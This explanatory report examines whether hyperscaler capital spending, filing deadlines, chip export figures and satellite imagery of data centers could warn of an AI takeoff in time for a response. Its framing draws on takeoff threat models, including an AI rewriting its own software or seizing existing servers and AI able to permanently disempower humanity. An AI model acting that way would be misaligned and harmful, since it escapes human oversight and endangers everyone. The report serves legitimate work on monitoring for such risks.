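# Could capital spending data reveal an AI takeoff in time? Planning horizons, reporting lags and takeoff speed

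## What a takeoff is, what capital spending measures, and when a warning comes in time

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Some researchers think it could last decades, and others think months or less. Companies that build data centers for AI plan their purchases one to three years ahead, and the publicly traded ones report their spending every quarter. If a takeoff changed what they ordered, the published figures would eventually change too. The figures work as a warning only if someone can still act on them, which depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how many months pass between its start and a finished response.

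This question may soon be practical. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without it.

### How long a takeoff lasts

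Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), a takeoff runs from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and he sorted takeoffs by clock time. Slow ones take decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives his model as one equation:

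rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom expected the effort to grow during a takeoff, at first because the AI's new abilities would attract interest and money, and later because the AI would do most of the work on itself. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. The summary disputes this argument. One objection in the discussion below it is that all sorts of projects attract more effort all the time, but none grows until it supplies about as much of its own inputs as the rest of the world does.

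A year before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, allowed for an even wider range. He wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the time from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might be "months or years, or days or seconds". He considered seconds less absurd than they sound because a processor performs billions of operations per second, while a neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover from firing.

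Yudkowsky used a nuclear pile to show how much the speed of reinvestment matters. In the first pile, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If all of them had come out immediately, with the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. New chip factories are a bit like the late neutrons. An AI that has to wait for them improves slowly, but the AI in his "hard takeoff" doesn't wait, because it rewrites its own software or gets hold of existing servers.

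Yudkowsky contrasted this with a view he attributed, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson. In that view, no single AI matters much relative to the whole world economy, and growth speeds up gradually until output takes between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky granted that such a timescale "gives humans some chance to react".

Quarterly accounts would come too late to warn of what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, but in plenty of time to warn of a slow one. His moderate class ranges from a couple of months to about nine years, which is much too wide to determine whether the accounts would give warning in time.

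The length also depends on where the clock starts and stops. The usual start is AGI, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a human professional, and the usual end is superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both terms "very slippery". Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy shows how much the choice can matter, because a single framework gives three quite different lengths:

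- From AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the general economy to AI that could automate all of them, the median is 2.9 years.
- The same step for tasks in software and hardware research has a median of 4.3 years. AI probably gets to a fifth of those tasks well before it gets to a fifth of the economy, so the clock starts earlier.
- From AGI to superintelligence, Davidson's best guess is under a year.

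Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". A one-off success such as automated driving could meet a 5% threshold, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. His main measure of takeoff also ends about where Bostrom's begins, so a "three-year takeoff" and a "takeoff of under a year" can describe consecutive periods in the same scenario. Choosing other end points changes the estimated length of takeoff by a factor of four or five. Uncertainty about the inputs has a larger effect. With the end points of the 2.9-year estimate held fixed, the model's 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.8 and 12.5 years.

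Newer forecasts use different start and end points again. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has one milestone for AI that replaces a developer's entire coding staff and a later one for AI that makes all its human researchers obsolete. Counting from the earlier milestone adds a stage to the takeoff. The model defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts at full automation of AI research and sets no such end point, because it measures how many years of ordinary progress fit into one. Cotra prefers to look outside the laboratory, at how fast fields such as batteries, materials and robotics advance compared with their old pace. By that measure, someone can expect AGI very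 soon and still expect a slow takeoff.

The automation of AI research seems the right starting point for judging whether a warning comes in time, because progress could begin to exceed its usual pace from then on. A forecast that starts at AGI leaves out months or years in which capital spending might already have changed. A forecast that starts when AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work may also leave out some of that time, if AI research is automated first.

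### What capital spending measures

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers. It is one of several traces a project leaves. Suppose a company decides in January to build a $10 billion data center.

In February the company signs contracts for the construction work, the transformers and the servers. These are purchase commitments, meaning that the company has promised to buy but hasn't yet paid most of the money, which doesn't yet count as capex. In April, when it publishes its first-quarter results, it tells investors that it will spend $4 billion more on capital this year than it had planned. That is guidance, a company's published forecast of its own spending or revenue. Over the next year and a half the building goes up and the equipment arrives, and each quarter's accounts include part of the capex.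 The servers start work in October of the second year. The lead time, from ordering the capacity to being able to use it, is 20 months.

Someone watching only capex would see the project grow slowly over six or seven quarters. Reading the guidance as well would reveal in April of the first year that something had changed, but probably not what the extra money was for.

Capex also leaves out much of what goes into AI progress, including researchers' salaries, electricity bills and, as a rule, the ordinary rent that an AI developer pays for cloud computing. The capital spending on rented machines usually appears in the accounts of the hyperscaler that owns them (one of the few companies, such as Amazon or Microsoft, that run the largest cloud data centers), mixed in with spending for its other customers.

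The Open Philanthropy model makes the gap easier to see. It tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. For the largest training run,

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent on computation

so the growth rates of the three factors add up to the growth rate of the whole. Better software needs no capital spending at all. The dollars in the last factor are dollars for one training run, and a developer can raise that sum without any new chips existing, by giving the run a bigger share of the chips already in the world. In the model, takeoffs of under a year come mostly from two conditions. One is a short distance to cross combined with plenty of room to shift chips into the largest run, and the other is AI research that is already heavily automated when the clock starts. Neither needs a burst of construction.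 The quickest takeoffs might therefore be the ones that barely register in capex, which is an awkward property for a warning system.

### The timing condition

Four delays stand between the start of a takeoff and a finished response. A warning comes in time if

spending delay + reporting lag + confirmation delay + response time < length of the takeoff

The spending delay is the time from the start of the takeoff until orders or spending change because of it. The reporting lag is the time from that change until someone publishes a figure that shows it. The confirmation delay is the further time analysts need to tell a real change from noise or an existing trend. The response time is the time a government or company needs to decide on an action and carry it out.

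As an illustration, suppose the delays are 3, 2, 3 and 3 months. Companies change their orders in month 3 of the takeoff, the figures come out in month 5, analysts are convinced in month 8, and the response is complete in month 11.

| Length of takeoff | Result with an 11-month total |
|---|---|
| 4 months | Over a month before the figures come out |
| 1 year | In time, with 1 month to spare |
| 3 years | In time, with 25 months to spare |

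In the one-year case, if analysts wait for one more quarter of data before reaching a conclusion, the total rises to 14 months and the response comes too late. In the three-year case, every delay could triple, for a total of 33 months, and the response would still come in time. A government can shorten the total by drafting its plan before confirmation.

The condition treats any action that finishes before the end of the takeoff as useful, which may be wrong. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson places the danger point before superintelligence. He thinks that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it very likely could also permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to. If so, the real deadline is the last date on which an action would still work, which could fall well before the end of a takeoff on most definitions. The condition is therefore necessary for a useful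 warning but may not be sufficient.

Of the four terms, the spending delay is the hardest to estimate from theory. Bostrom's account suggests a short delay, because a project that has just reached human level could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware, and its owners would presumably start buying at once. Yudkowsky expected an AI to choose the investment with the highest return per unit of time, and he compared a return of 100-fold in a year with one of 1.001-fold in an hour. Compounded over a year, the hourly return comes to about 6,300-fold. Investments range from improving code, which is the hourly kind, through renting computing time, to building chip factories, which is the yearly kind. On that reasoning, large hardware orders come last, possibly after the takeoff is over.

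The spending delay can also be negative, because companies may build in expectation of a takeoff. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* makes the related point that if hardware is cheap and helpful, it would be surprising for a project to reach human-level AI without already using a lot of it. If companies place their orders six months before the takeoff begins, the sum becomes −6 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 2 months, and even the four-month takeoff passes the test.

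That result is probably too optimistic. Orders placed in advance are evidence of what executives expect, and executives can be wrong. They would also place much the same orders if they merely expected strong demand for chatbots, so three months is unlikely to be enough to work out whether a takeoff is under way. With nine months for confirmation, the total is eight months, which is too slow for the four-month takeoff but fast enough for the one-year takeoff. Early spending moves much of the difficulty from the spending delay to the confirmation delay, and it risks false alarms, since companies can build for a takeoff that never comes.

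Lead time is easy to confuse with the reporting lag, but it is not part of the sum. An order can be visible long before it delivers any capacity. The invented data center took 20 months to deliver any computing power, but its owner told investors about the extra spending two months after signing the contracts. In contrast, a company that buys servers from a supplier's stock can have them running within weeks, long before the quarter's accounts come out.

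Lead times still matter, because they limit what hardware can do during a takeoff. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* focuses on software because developers can apply a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes substantial time to produce at scale. The AI Futures Project likewise gives hardware longer lead times than software research, although Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, thinks a year might be enough for automated hardware research and production to make a substantial difference. With a lead time of 20 months, a data center ordered on the first day of a one-year takeoff opens eight months after the takeoff ends. A company that wants new data centers for a takeoff that short has to order them before it starts, and gains little by ordering them later.

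## How quickly spending is reported, from purchase order to published figure

Companies have to order capacity far ahead, so an outsider would get earlier warning from the order than from the finished data center. Under US accounting rules, companies usually disclose large orders within a few months of signing, but only as part of a much larger total. The spending itself is reported later, after a delay that depends on payment terms, leases and when in the quarter the servers arrive.

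### One server order

Suppose a hyperscaler orders $1 billion of servers on June 15, 2026. The dates below, apart from the legal deadlines, are invented but typical of a large American company whose financial year matches the calendar year.

| Date | What happens | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| June 15 | The company signs the contract | Usually nothing |
| July 30 | It files its report for April to June | A higher total for purchase commitments, in the notes |
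| August 20 | The servers arrive | Nothing |
| September 20 | The company pays | Nothing |
| September 30 | The quarter ends | Nothing |
| October 28 | Earnings release and call | Capex for the quarter, with the $1 billion somewhere in it |
| November 9 | Deadline for the July-to-September report | New totals for commitments, leases and unpaid bills |
| March 1, 2027 | Deadline for the annual report | Audited capex for the whole year |

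The quarterly report is Form 10-Q, which companies listed in the US file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, larger companies have 40 days from the end of the quarter to file it and the rest have 45. The annual report, Form 10-K, replaces the 10-Q for the last quarter of the year, and the largest companies have 60 days to file it.

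Hyperscalers rarely take the full 40 days. They first publish an earnings release, which they attach to a Form 8-K (the form for news between regular reports), and hold a call with analysts. Alphabet (2025) did this on October 29, 2025, 29 days after its quarter ended. The 10-Q tends to follow within a day or two. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News, So Why Keep It?* argues that the 10-Q is valuable because it gives investors a standardized, reviewed record. But earnings releases often leave out purchase commitments, which then first appear in the 10-Q.

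In the example, the order becomes visible in the commitments note after 45 days, and the capex becomes visible after 135. The note is much harder to interpret because it gives a total that can also include power contracts and network equipment. At the largest companies, this total is now hundreds of billions of dollars, so nobody could pick out a single $1 billion order. The total also falls whenever a delivery arrives, and it may leave out orders that the company is free to cancel.

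Payment terms can delay reporting by another quarter, because Alphabet and Amazon count capex when they pay for it. If the supplier in the example allowed 60 days, the company would pay on October 19, and the spending would first appear in the October to December results, published in late January. By then, more than seven months after the order, the servers might have been running since September. A reader could find the purchase sooner in the line for equipment received but not yet paid for.

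### How old the money is

Alphabet and Microsoft both published results on October 28, 2026. Alphabet's figures ran from July to September, as Li (2026) noted in *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion*, and Microsoft's covered the same three months. A dollar that either company spent on September 30 was 28 days old by then, and a dollar spent on July 1 was 119 days old. If the spending was even, the average dollar was about 73 days old. (Spending was rising, so the true average was perhaps a day or two lower.)

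Two days later, capex figures were available for all four of the biggest buyers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined total for the quarter at over $210 billion, up 22% from the previous quarter and 84% from a year earlier.

The 73-day average slightly overstates how useful the data are for warning. Suppose these companies had raised their daily spending by 30% on August 16, halfway through the quarter. The quarter's total would have been only 15% higher than otherwise, less than the 22% by which spending grew anyway. The first full quarter at the new rate would be October to December, and the companies would report it in late January, more than five months after the change.

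When in a quarter spending changes can by itself determine whether a warning comes in time. The 11-month illustration in the previous section included a reporting lag of two months, which is close to the average. If spending instead changes on the first day of a quarter and nobody notices until the results come out, the lag is nearly four months. The total becomes about 13 months, so the response to a one-year takeoff finishes about a month late.

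Company guidance reduces some of this delay. In Fitzgerald's tally, the four companies' combined guidance for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped to $720–740 billion in October. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. That left roughly $205–225 billion for the last quarter, so readers could infer in October, three months before the accounts were published, that the companies expected spending to stay about level.

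The January guidance was about an eighth below the companies' own later estimates. Guidance covers a later period than the accounts, but companies usually update it only when they publish results.

### Leases and outside vehicles

A company that rents a data center may sign the lease years before the building opens. Under US rules, the lease goes onto the balance sheet only when the landlord hands over the building or the equipment. Until then, the company includes it in a total, reported in the notes, for leases that have not started.

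The next step depends on the type of lease. A finance lease is close to a purchase, for instance because it lasts for most of the asset's useful life, while an operating lease is more like ordinary rent. Microsoft includes finance leases in its headline capex and counts their whole value when the lease starts. Companies that count only cash paid for property and equipment leave that value out.

Headline capex and cash capex can differ enough to mislead. For July to September 2025, Microsoft's headline capex was $34.9 billion, but it paid only $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. A Chinese news roundup, *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%* (罗, 2026), puts Microsoft's cash capex for the same quarter of 2026 at $39.37 billion, more than double. Mistakenly comparing that with the 2025 headline figure would give growth of only 13%.

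Leases also make capex depend on other companies' building schedules. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October 2026, and Fitzgerald reports that the reason was delayed "third party capacity deliveries". If those were leases, as seems likely, Microsoft had already committed to the capacity and the landlords were late. An analyst could have mistaken the cut for a sign of weaker demand for AI.

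An off-balance-sheet vehicle is a separate company that owns and finances a project, so that the project's assets and debts stay out of the user's accounts. In October 2025 Meta put its Hyperion data center in Louisiana into a joint venture, 80% of which is owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The venture expected to spend about $27 billion on buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, and Meta rents the site as it opens. Most of the construction cost therefore never enters Meta's capex. Meta instead records its stake and its lease obligations, and later the rent. Deals of this size tend to make the news the same day, so newspaper readers learned of the project well before anyone relying on capex could have.

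### Nvidia's calendar and the monthly figures

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, ends its quarters in late January, April, July and October. It published results for the quarter from July 28 to October 26, 2025 on November 19, when the sales were 24 to 114 days old. The hyperscalers' figures are about as old when they come out, but their quarters end about a month earlier, so which figures come out first depends on the month. If Nvidia sold a chip on October 1, 2025, the sale was in the revenue it published 49 days later. A cloud company that bought a server that day published its spending in late January, after almost four months. For August and September, the hyperscalers' figures come out about three weeks before Nvidia's.

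Nvidia also sells many of its chips to manufacturers that build them into servers, so its revenue can rise some weeks before the companies buying those servers record any capex. Oracle, another large builder of data centers, has quarters ending in August, November, February and May, so its results add some data at other points in the year.

Several other figures are faster.

| Figure | When it comes out | Age of the data |
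|---|---|---|
| Korean exports, first 10 days of the month | Around the 11th | 1 to 10 days |
| Korean exports, first 20 days | Around the 21st | 1 to 20 days |
| Form 8-K | After particular events | Up to four business days |
| Taiwanese exports | Monthly, around the 8th | 8 to 38 days |
| TSMC revenue | Monthly, around the 10th | 10 to 40 days |
| US construction spending | Monthly, about a month after the month ends | 31 to 62 days |
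| Hyperscaler results | Quarterly, after about four weeks | 28 to 119 days |

The monthly revenue report from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, is probably the most useful of these. TSMC's customers include Nvidia, as well as Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, so its revenue covers most of the industry. But the monthly figure also includes phone chips, and TSMC splits its revenue by type of product only once a quarter. When its most advanced production lines are full, more orders can't make its revenue jump. Taiwan also requires monthly revenue reports from its other listed companies, including server makers such as Quanta and Wiwynn, whose sales are closer to what hyperscalers receive.

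South Korea's customs service is the fastest source. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the memory that AI chips need, and its ten-day export figures have a separate line for semiconductors. That line combines AI memory with memory for phones and laptops, and it measures value, so a rise in price can't be distinguished from a rise in volume. Holidays also distort comparisons between years. Total exports in the first ten days of October 2025 were about 15% lower than a year earlier, but there were only 3.5 working days, against 5.5 the year before, and exports per working day rose by about a third.

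Taiwan's trade figures group servers with other computing and communications equipment in a broad category, and list exports by destination. A jump in shipments to the US is decent evidence of data center building there. The figures exclude servers that Taiwanese companies assemble in Mexico or the US.

The US Census Bureau's construction figures have a separate line for data centers. It counts buildings regardless of who owns them, so it includes projects like Hyperion, but it leaves out the servers, which make up most of the cost of an AI data center. The Bureau also revises the figures in later months, and the federal shutdown in the autumn of 2025 delayed the August construction figure by more than six weeks. Satellite images can show some of the same building work sooner.

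Form 8-K is the only one of these that can reveal a single contract. A company has four business days to report a major agreement, but the rule mostly exempts agreements made in the ordinary course of business, which for a hyperscaler includes buying servers. The seller sometimes discloses more than the buyer. CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, signed an order with Meta worth up to about $14.2 billion on September 25, 2025, and disclosed it in an 8-K five days later.

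Apart from the 8-K, all of these measure production, shipments or building work. If a laboratory doubled its chip orders on the first day of a takeoff, Korean export figures could show it ten days later only if the chips were already in stock or prices reacted at once. The monthly figures shorten the reporting lag by weeks, but they don't shorten the time factories take to fill orders. They seem most useful for checking whether a rise in spending guidance is turning into hardware.

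### The proposal to report twice a year

Quarterly filing may become optional. On May 5, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file one report for the first half of the year, on a new Form 10-S, in place of three 10-Qs. The deadline would still be 40 or 45 days after the period ends. According to Deloitte, a company would choose each year on its 10-K and keep to that choice for the year. The SEC introduced half-yearly reports in 1955 and moved to quarterly ones in 1970.

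A dollar spent on January 1 must currently be reported by May 10, 129 days later. With Form 10-S, the deadline would be August 9, so the longest lag for a half-year report would be 220 days. Spending in the second half of the year could take even longer to appear, because a company that took the full 60 days to file its 10-K would first report a dollar spent on July 1 in a regular report on March 1, 243 days later. A lag of 220 days, or just over seven months, would raise the 11-month total in the earlier illustration to about 16 months.

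Large companies would probably not leave investors waiting that long. SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) wrote in a footnote to the statement accompanying the proposal that the change would not affect how often companies publish earnings releases or hold earnings calls, which companies decide for themselves. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) interprets the proposal the same way.

British experience suggests the same. The UK dropped compulsory quarterly reporting in 2014, and Investcentre cites research by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, which found that barely 10% of UK-listed companies stopped. However, some of the updates that UK companies now give between half-yearly results are only a line long. In the US, McGee reports that JPMorgan Chase broadly supports the proposal but would keep giving quarterly guidance. A strategist she quotes expects fund managers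 to reconsider their holdings in any established company that switches.

So the hyperscalers would probably still publish capex figures every quarter, but they would be less likely to publish the notes to their financial statements that often. A company that replaced its 10-Qs with earnings releases could report capex four times a year but report purchase commitments and unstarted leases, where a new order appears first, only twice.

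The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, argues in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that fewer observations make it harder to identify trends in time. An analyst who wants one more data point before warning of a takeoff now waits three months for it. Half-yearly reports would extend that wait to six months, in addition to lengthening the reporting lag.

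Other opponents worry mainly about fairness and fraud. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a campaign page, argues that executives would know the results for six months before the public instead of three, and would personally certify the accounts half as often. It expects cost pressure to make half-yearly reporting standard once large companies adopt it, and notes that the drug company Eli Lilly already anticipates dropping the 10-Q. Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026) describes a CFA Institute survey of nearly 4,000 members, in which 62% opposed a move to half-yearly reports and about 85% were concerned that companies would become harder to compare.

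The SEC received more than 200,000 letters on its proposal to allow optional semiannual reporting. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, counted over 170,000 original letters as of August 8 and found that 99.5% opposed the proposal, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Parker Poe's *SEC Proposal to Allow Optional Semiannual Reporting Draws Significant Investor Protection Concerns* (2026) reports that business groups have largely supported it.

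Atkins replied that many of the letters misunderstood the proposal, which would give companies a choice and would not abolish quarterly disclosure. In May he had said "Let the market decide" in an interview that Chief Investment Officer's *Atkins* (2026) covered. According to Governance Intelligence, his example was a biotech company with no revenue that has to file a 10-Q while it waits years for a drug approval. The example is fair but has little bearing on companies that spend $50 billion a quarter. The SEC asked for comments on whether to limit the option to certain types of company, such as smaller ones. Limiting it to smaller companies would leave the hyperscalers' filings as they are.

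All three SEC commissioners are Republicans, and Governance Intelligence judged in August that they appeared to have the votes to adopt the rule. It was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported a group of Wharton professors' view that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. So in December 2026, companies still have to file every quarter. If the SEC adopts the rule soon, a company could opt in on the 10-K it files in March 2027 and file its only interim report that August, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*. The 220-day case could therefore arise in 2027, the year for which Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher.

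### Which AI developers publish accounts

None of these rules helps much with a developer that has no public accounts. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models, so these companies' quarterly accounts include spending on their laboratories, but readers can rarely separate it from other spending. Anthropic now publishes figures too, and its results for July to September 2026 became public in a securities filing on November 2, 33 days after the quarter ended. xAI has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, so its spending is mixed with spending on rockets and satellites unless SpaceX reports it separately.

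As far as is publicly known, OpenAI does not yet file quarterly accounts, but its suppliers include its orders in their reported backlogs, the value of contracts signed but not yet fulfilled. Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73% in a year but about level with the previous quarter, according to 罗. A backlog grows as soon as a customer signs, so it is the seller's counterpart of a purchase commitment. But it combines many customers' orders, and an outsider usually can't tell whether an order came from a laboratory or a bank.

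In China, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu report quarterly. The model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Rules there require results only twice a year and allow two months to publish those for the first half. Money that either company spends on January 1 can therefore stay out of the public figures until the end of August, about eight months later. ByteDance and DeepSeek, which are privately owned, publish no comparable accounts.

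## How long data centers and chip supply take to expand

OpenAI doesn't file quarterly accounts, but outsiders can follow the construction of the data centers that hold its chips through satellite images and building permits. These show when work starts at a site, when the roof goes on and when the cooling equipment arrives, so outsiders can measure how long each stage takes. If a new campus takes two years to build, most of the construction spending in the first year of a takeoff follows from decisions that companies made before the takeoff began.

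### The fastest build

The fastest large data center build is probably xAI's first Colossus, in Memphis. *Colossus 1* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, dates the first work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared at the site. It estimates that xAI had 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2, which was 131 days after work began. xAI's own figure is 122 days. A slide deck from the investment firm BOND quotes xAI as saying that others had told it to expect 24 months.

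xAI saved time by moving into a former Electrolux factory, so it didn't have to put up a shell, the outer building without the equipment inside. Growth after that was slower. The first 139 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment took a little over four months, and the next 139 MW took another five and a half. The site has never had more than about 340 MW.

The 131 days also exclude the time xAI spent securing 100,000 chips, which it may have ordered before work on the site began. Four months is therefore roughly how long such a project takes when the building already exists and the chips are on their way.

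### From cleared land to a gigawatt

Most of the largest AI data centers start with cleared land, because few companies have a large enough empty factory. For the sites it tracks, Epoch AI reported times of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt (1,000 MW), about as much electricity as a million American homes use (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). The one-year figure was xAI's projection for its second Colossus data center, and it turned out to be optimistic.

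Gigawatt figures here refer to total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads as well as IT power, the power used by the computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes by default that facility power is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for others. The last column below applies those ratios to Epoch AI's dated estimates of IT power, except at Abilene, where Epoch AI has a facility power figure for each building.

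| Site and main user | Work begins | First operation | One gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, xAI at first | April 2024 | 4 months | Never (340 MW of IT power) |
| Colossus 2, xAI | February 2025 | 8 months | 15 months |
| New Carlisle, Anthropic | February 2024 | 16 months | 25 months |
| Abilene, OpenAI | May 2024 | 16 months | 29 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | April 2023 | 30 months | Not in current plans |
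| Fairwater Wisconsin, Microsoft | July 2023 | 33 months | Not yet |

The data center in Abilene, Texas, illustrates the stages. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), builders began clearing land at the end of May 2024. Oracle, which owns the chips, started delivering server racks to the first building in June 2025, and the building was fully operational in late September. Preparing the site and building the shell therefore took about 13 months, and filling the building took another three. The other seven buildings opened in groups over the following 13 months, raising IT power from 103 MW to 824 MW.

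xAI moved much faster at Colossus 2. It cleared land in February 2025, and Epoch AI, in *Colossus 2* (2026), estimates that it had 239 MW of IT power by October 19, 490 MW by April 2026 and 946 MW by mid-June. The Microsoft sites look slow in comparison. At the Atlanta site, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* has two and a half years between the first clearing and the first working buildings. But the first building in Wisconsin, which took 33 months by Epoch AI's dates, has 369 MW of IT power, more than three times as much as one at Abilene. Microsoft also paused a later phase there in January 2025, so some of the difference is probably a matter of priorities.

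The choice of starting date can change these figures a lot. For the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) reports land clearing in February 2024 and seven working buildings about 16 months later, in June 2025. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction started in September 2024 and the same seven buildings were running seven months later. Someone watching for an expansion should use the earlier date, since the cleared ground was visible from then on. Counting from that date still understates the full lead time, because the company must have chosen the land and arranged power before then.

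Epoch AI's forecasts of November 2025 give an idea of how far ahead outsiders can predict data center capacity. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach a gigawatt in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. On its later estimates, all three were two to four months late. It expected Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio to reach a gigawatt in May, but its latest list puts the campus at 676 MW of IT power, which is probably still short of a gigawatt of total power. Errors of a few months hardly matter if a takeoff lasts three years, but they are a large part of a takeoff that lasts six months.

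### How satellite images date a building

The start of construction is the easiest stage to see. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, free, low-resolution images from the Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings. A new image is available roughly every three days, although clouds can hide a site. Epoch AI then buys sharper images and looks for rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation, a combination that few warehouses or factories have.

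Cooling equipment gives the size. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so the fans outside a building show roughly how much equipment it can run:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from things like lighting and power supplies. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 MW. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated 210 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document.

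Permits can reveal plans long before construction is visible in photographs. Most data centers have backup diesel generators, which need an air quality permit. The application often includes the generators' capacity, the number of planned buildings and a site plan. Epoch AI used a May 2026 permit application to work out the power capacity of 14 further buildings at New Carlisle that it doesn't expect to be running until March 2028. That is 22 months' notice. Capital spending would probably give far less, because servers and networks, which the owner usually buys last, make up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data center ($26 billion of the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power in Epoch AI's cost model).

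Images show when construction begins more reliably than when a building starts operating. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The first Wisconsin building looked complete on January 28, 2026, but Microsoft didn't announce that it was operating until April 16. Two buildings at Abilene looked complete in late March, and Epoch AI thinks they opened in late May. Construction start dates are therefore probably accurate to within weeks, but opening dates could easily be off by two or three months.

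Estimates of size have wider errors. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 1,000 MW, the real figure is probably between about 700 and 1,400 MW. The cooling method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Some revisions are large. In Epoch AI's data from June 2026, Prometheus had computing power equivalent to about 760,000 H100s in late May. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, which draws on images up to the end of August, gives 536,000. That campus is unusually hard to estimate because Meta built it from tents, leased space and ordinary data centers spread across a business park.

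Company statements can be less accurate than estimates based on images. On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that Colossus 2 was operating as the first gigawatt training cluster. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images suggested about 350 MW of cooling, and Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power that week. It probably passed a gigawatt between April and mid-June.

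Satellite data has two further weaknesses as a way to monitor for a takeoff. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%), and the smaller sites it misses could together hold a lot of capacity. Images also don't show who will use a building. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene after work had begun, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and Epoch AI's data now lists Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user.

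A sudden burst of building would also have to stand out from a steep trend. The computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a site twice as powerful as any that existed seven months earlier would only match the trend.

### Announced projects and real ones

The campuses in the table are famous and perhaps unrepresentative. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, covers 138 US projects due to open in 2025. Their total capacity was 9 gigawatts, or 82% of what the country added that year. The median time from the first structure to opening was five months shorter than for earlier projects, and large campuses took no longer than smaller ones. SynMax attributes the faster construction to standardized designs, better control of supplies and temporary structures. The fastest project was one of Meta's,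 where the company put chips in weatherproof tents before the permanent building was ready.

SynMax doesn't publish the median, so we can't tell whether five months is a tenth or a third of the usual time. Its figures also apply only to projects that break ground. Companies had announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, totaling over 30 gigawatts, but by April SynMax thought only around 200, totaling about 10 gigawatts, were likely to open that year. A surge in announcements during a takeoff would therefore be weak evidence that construction was increasing too.

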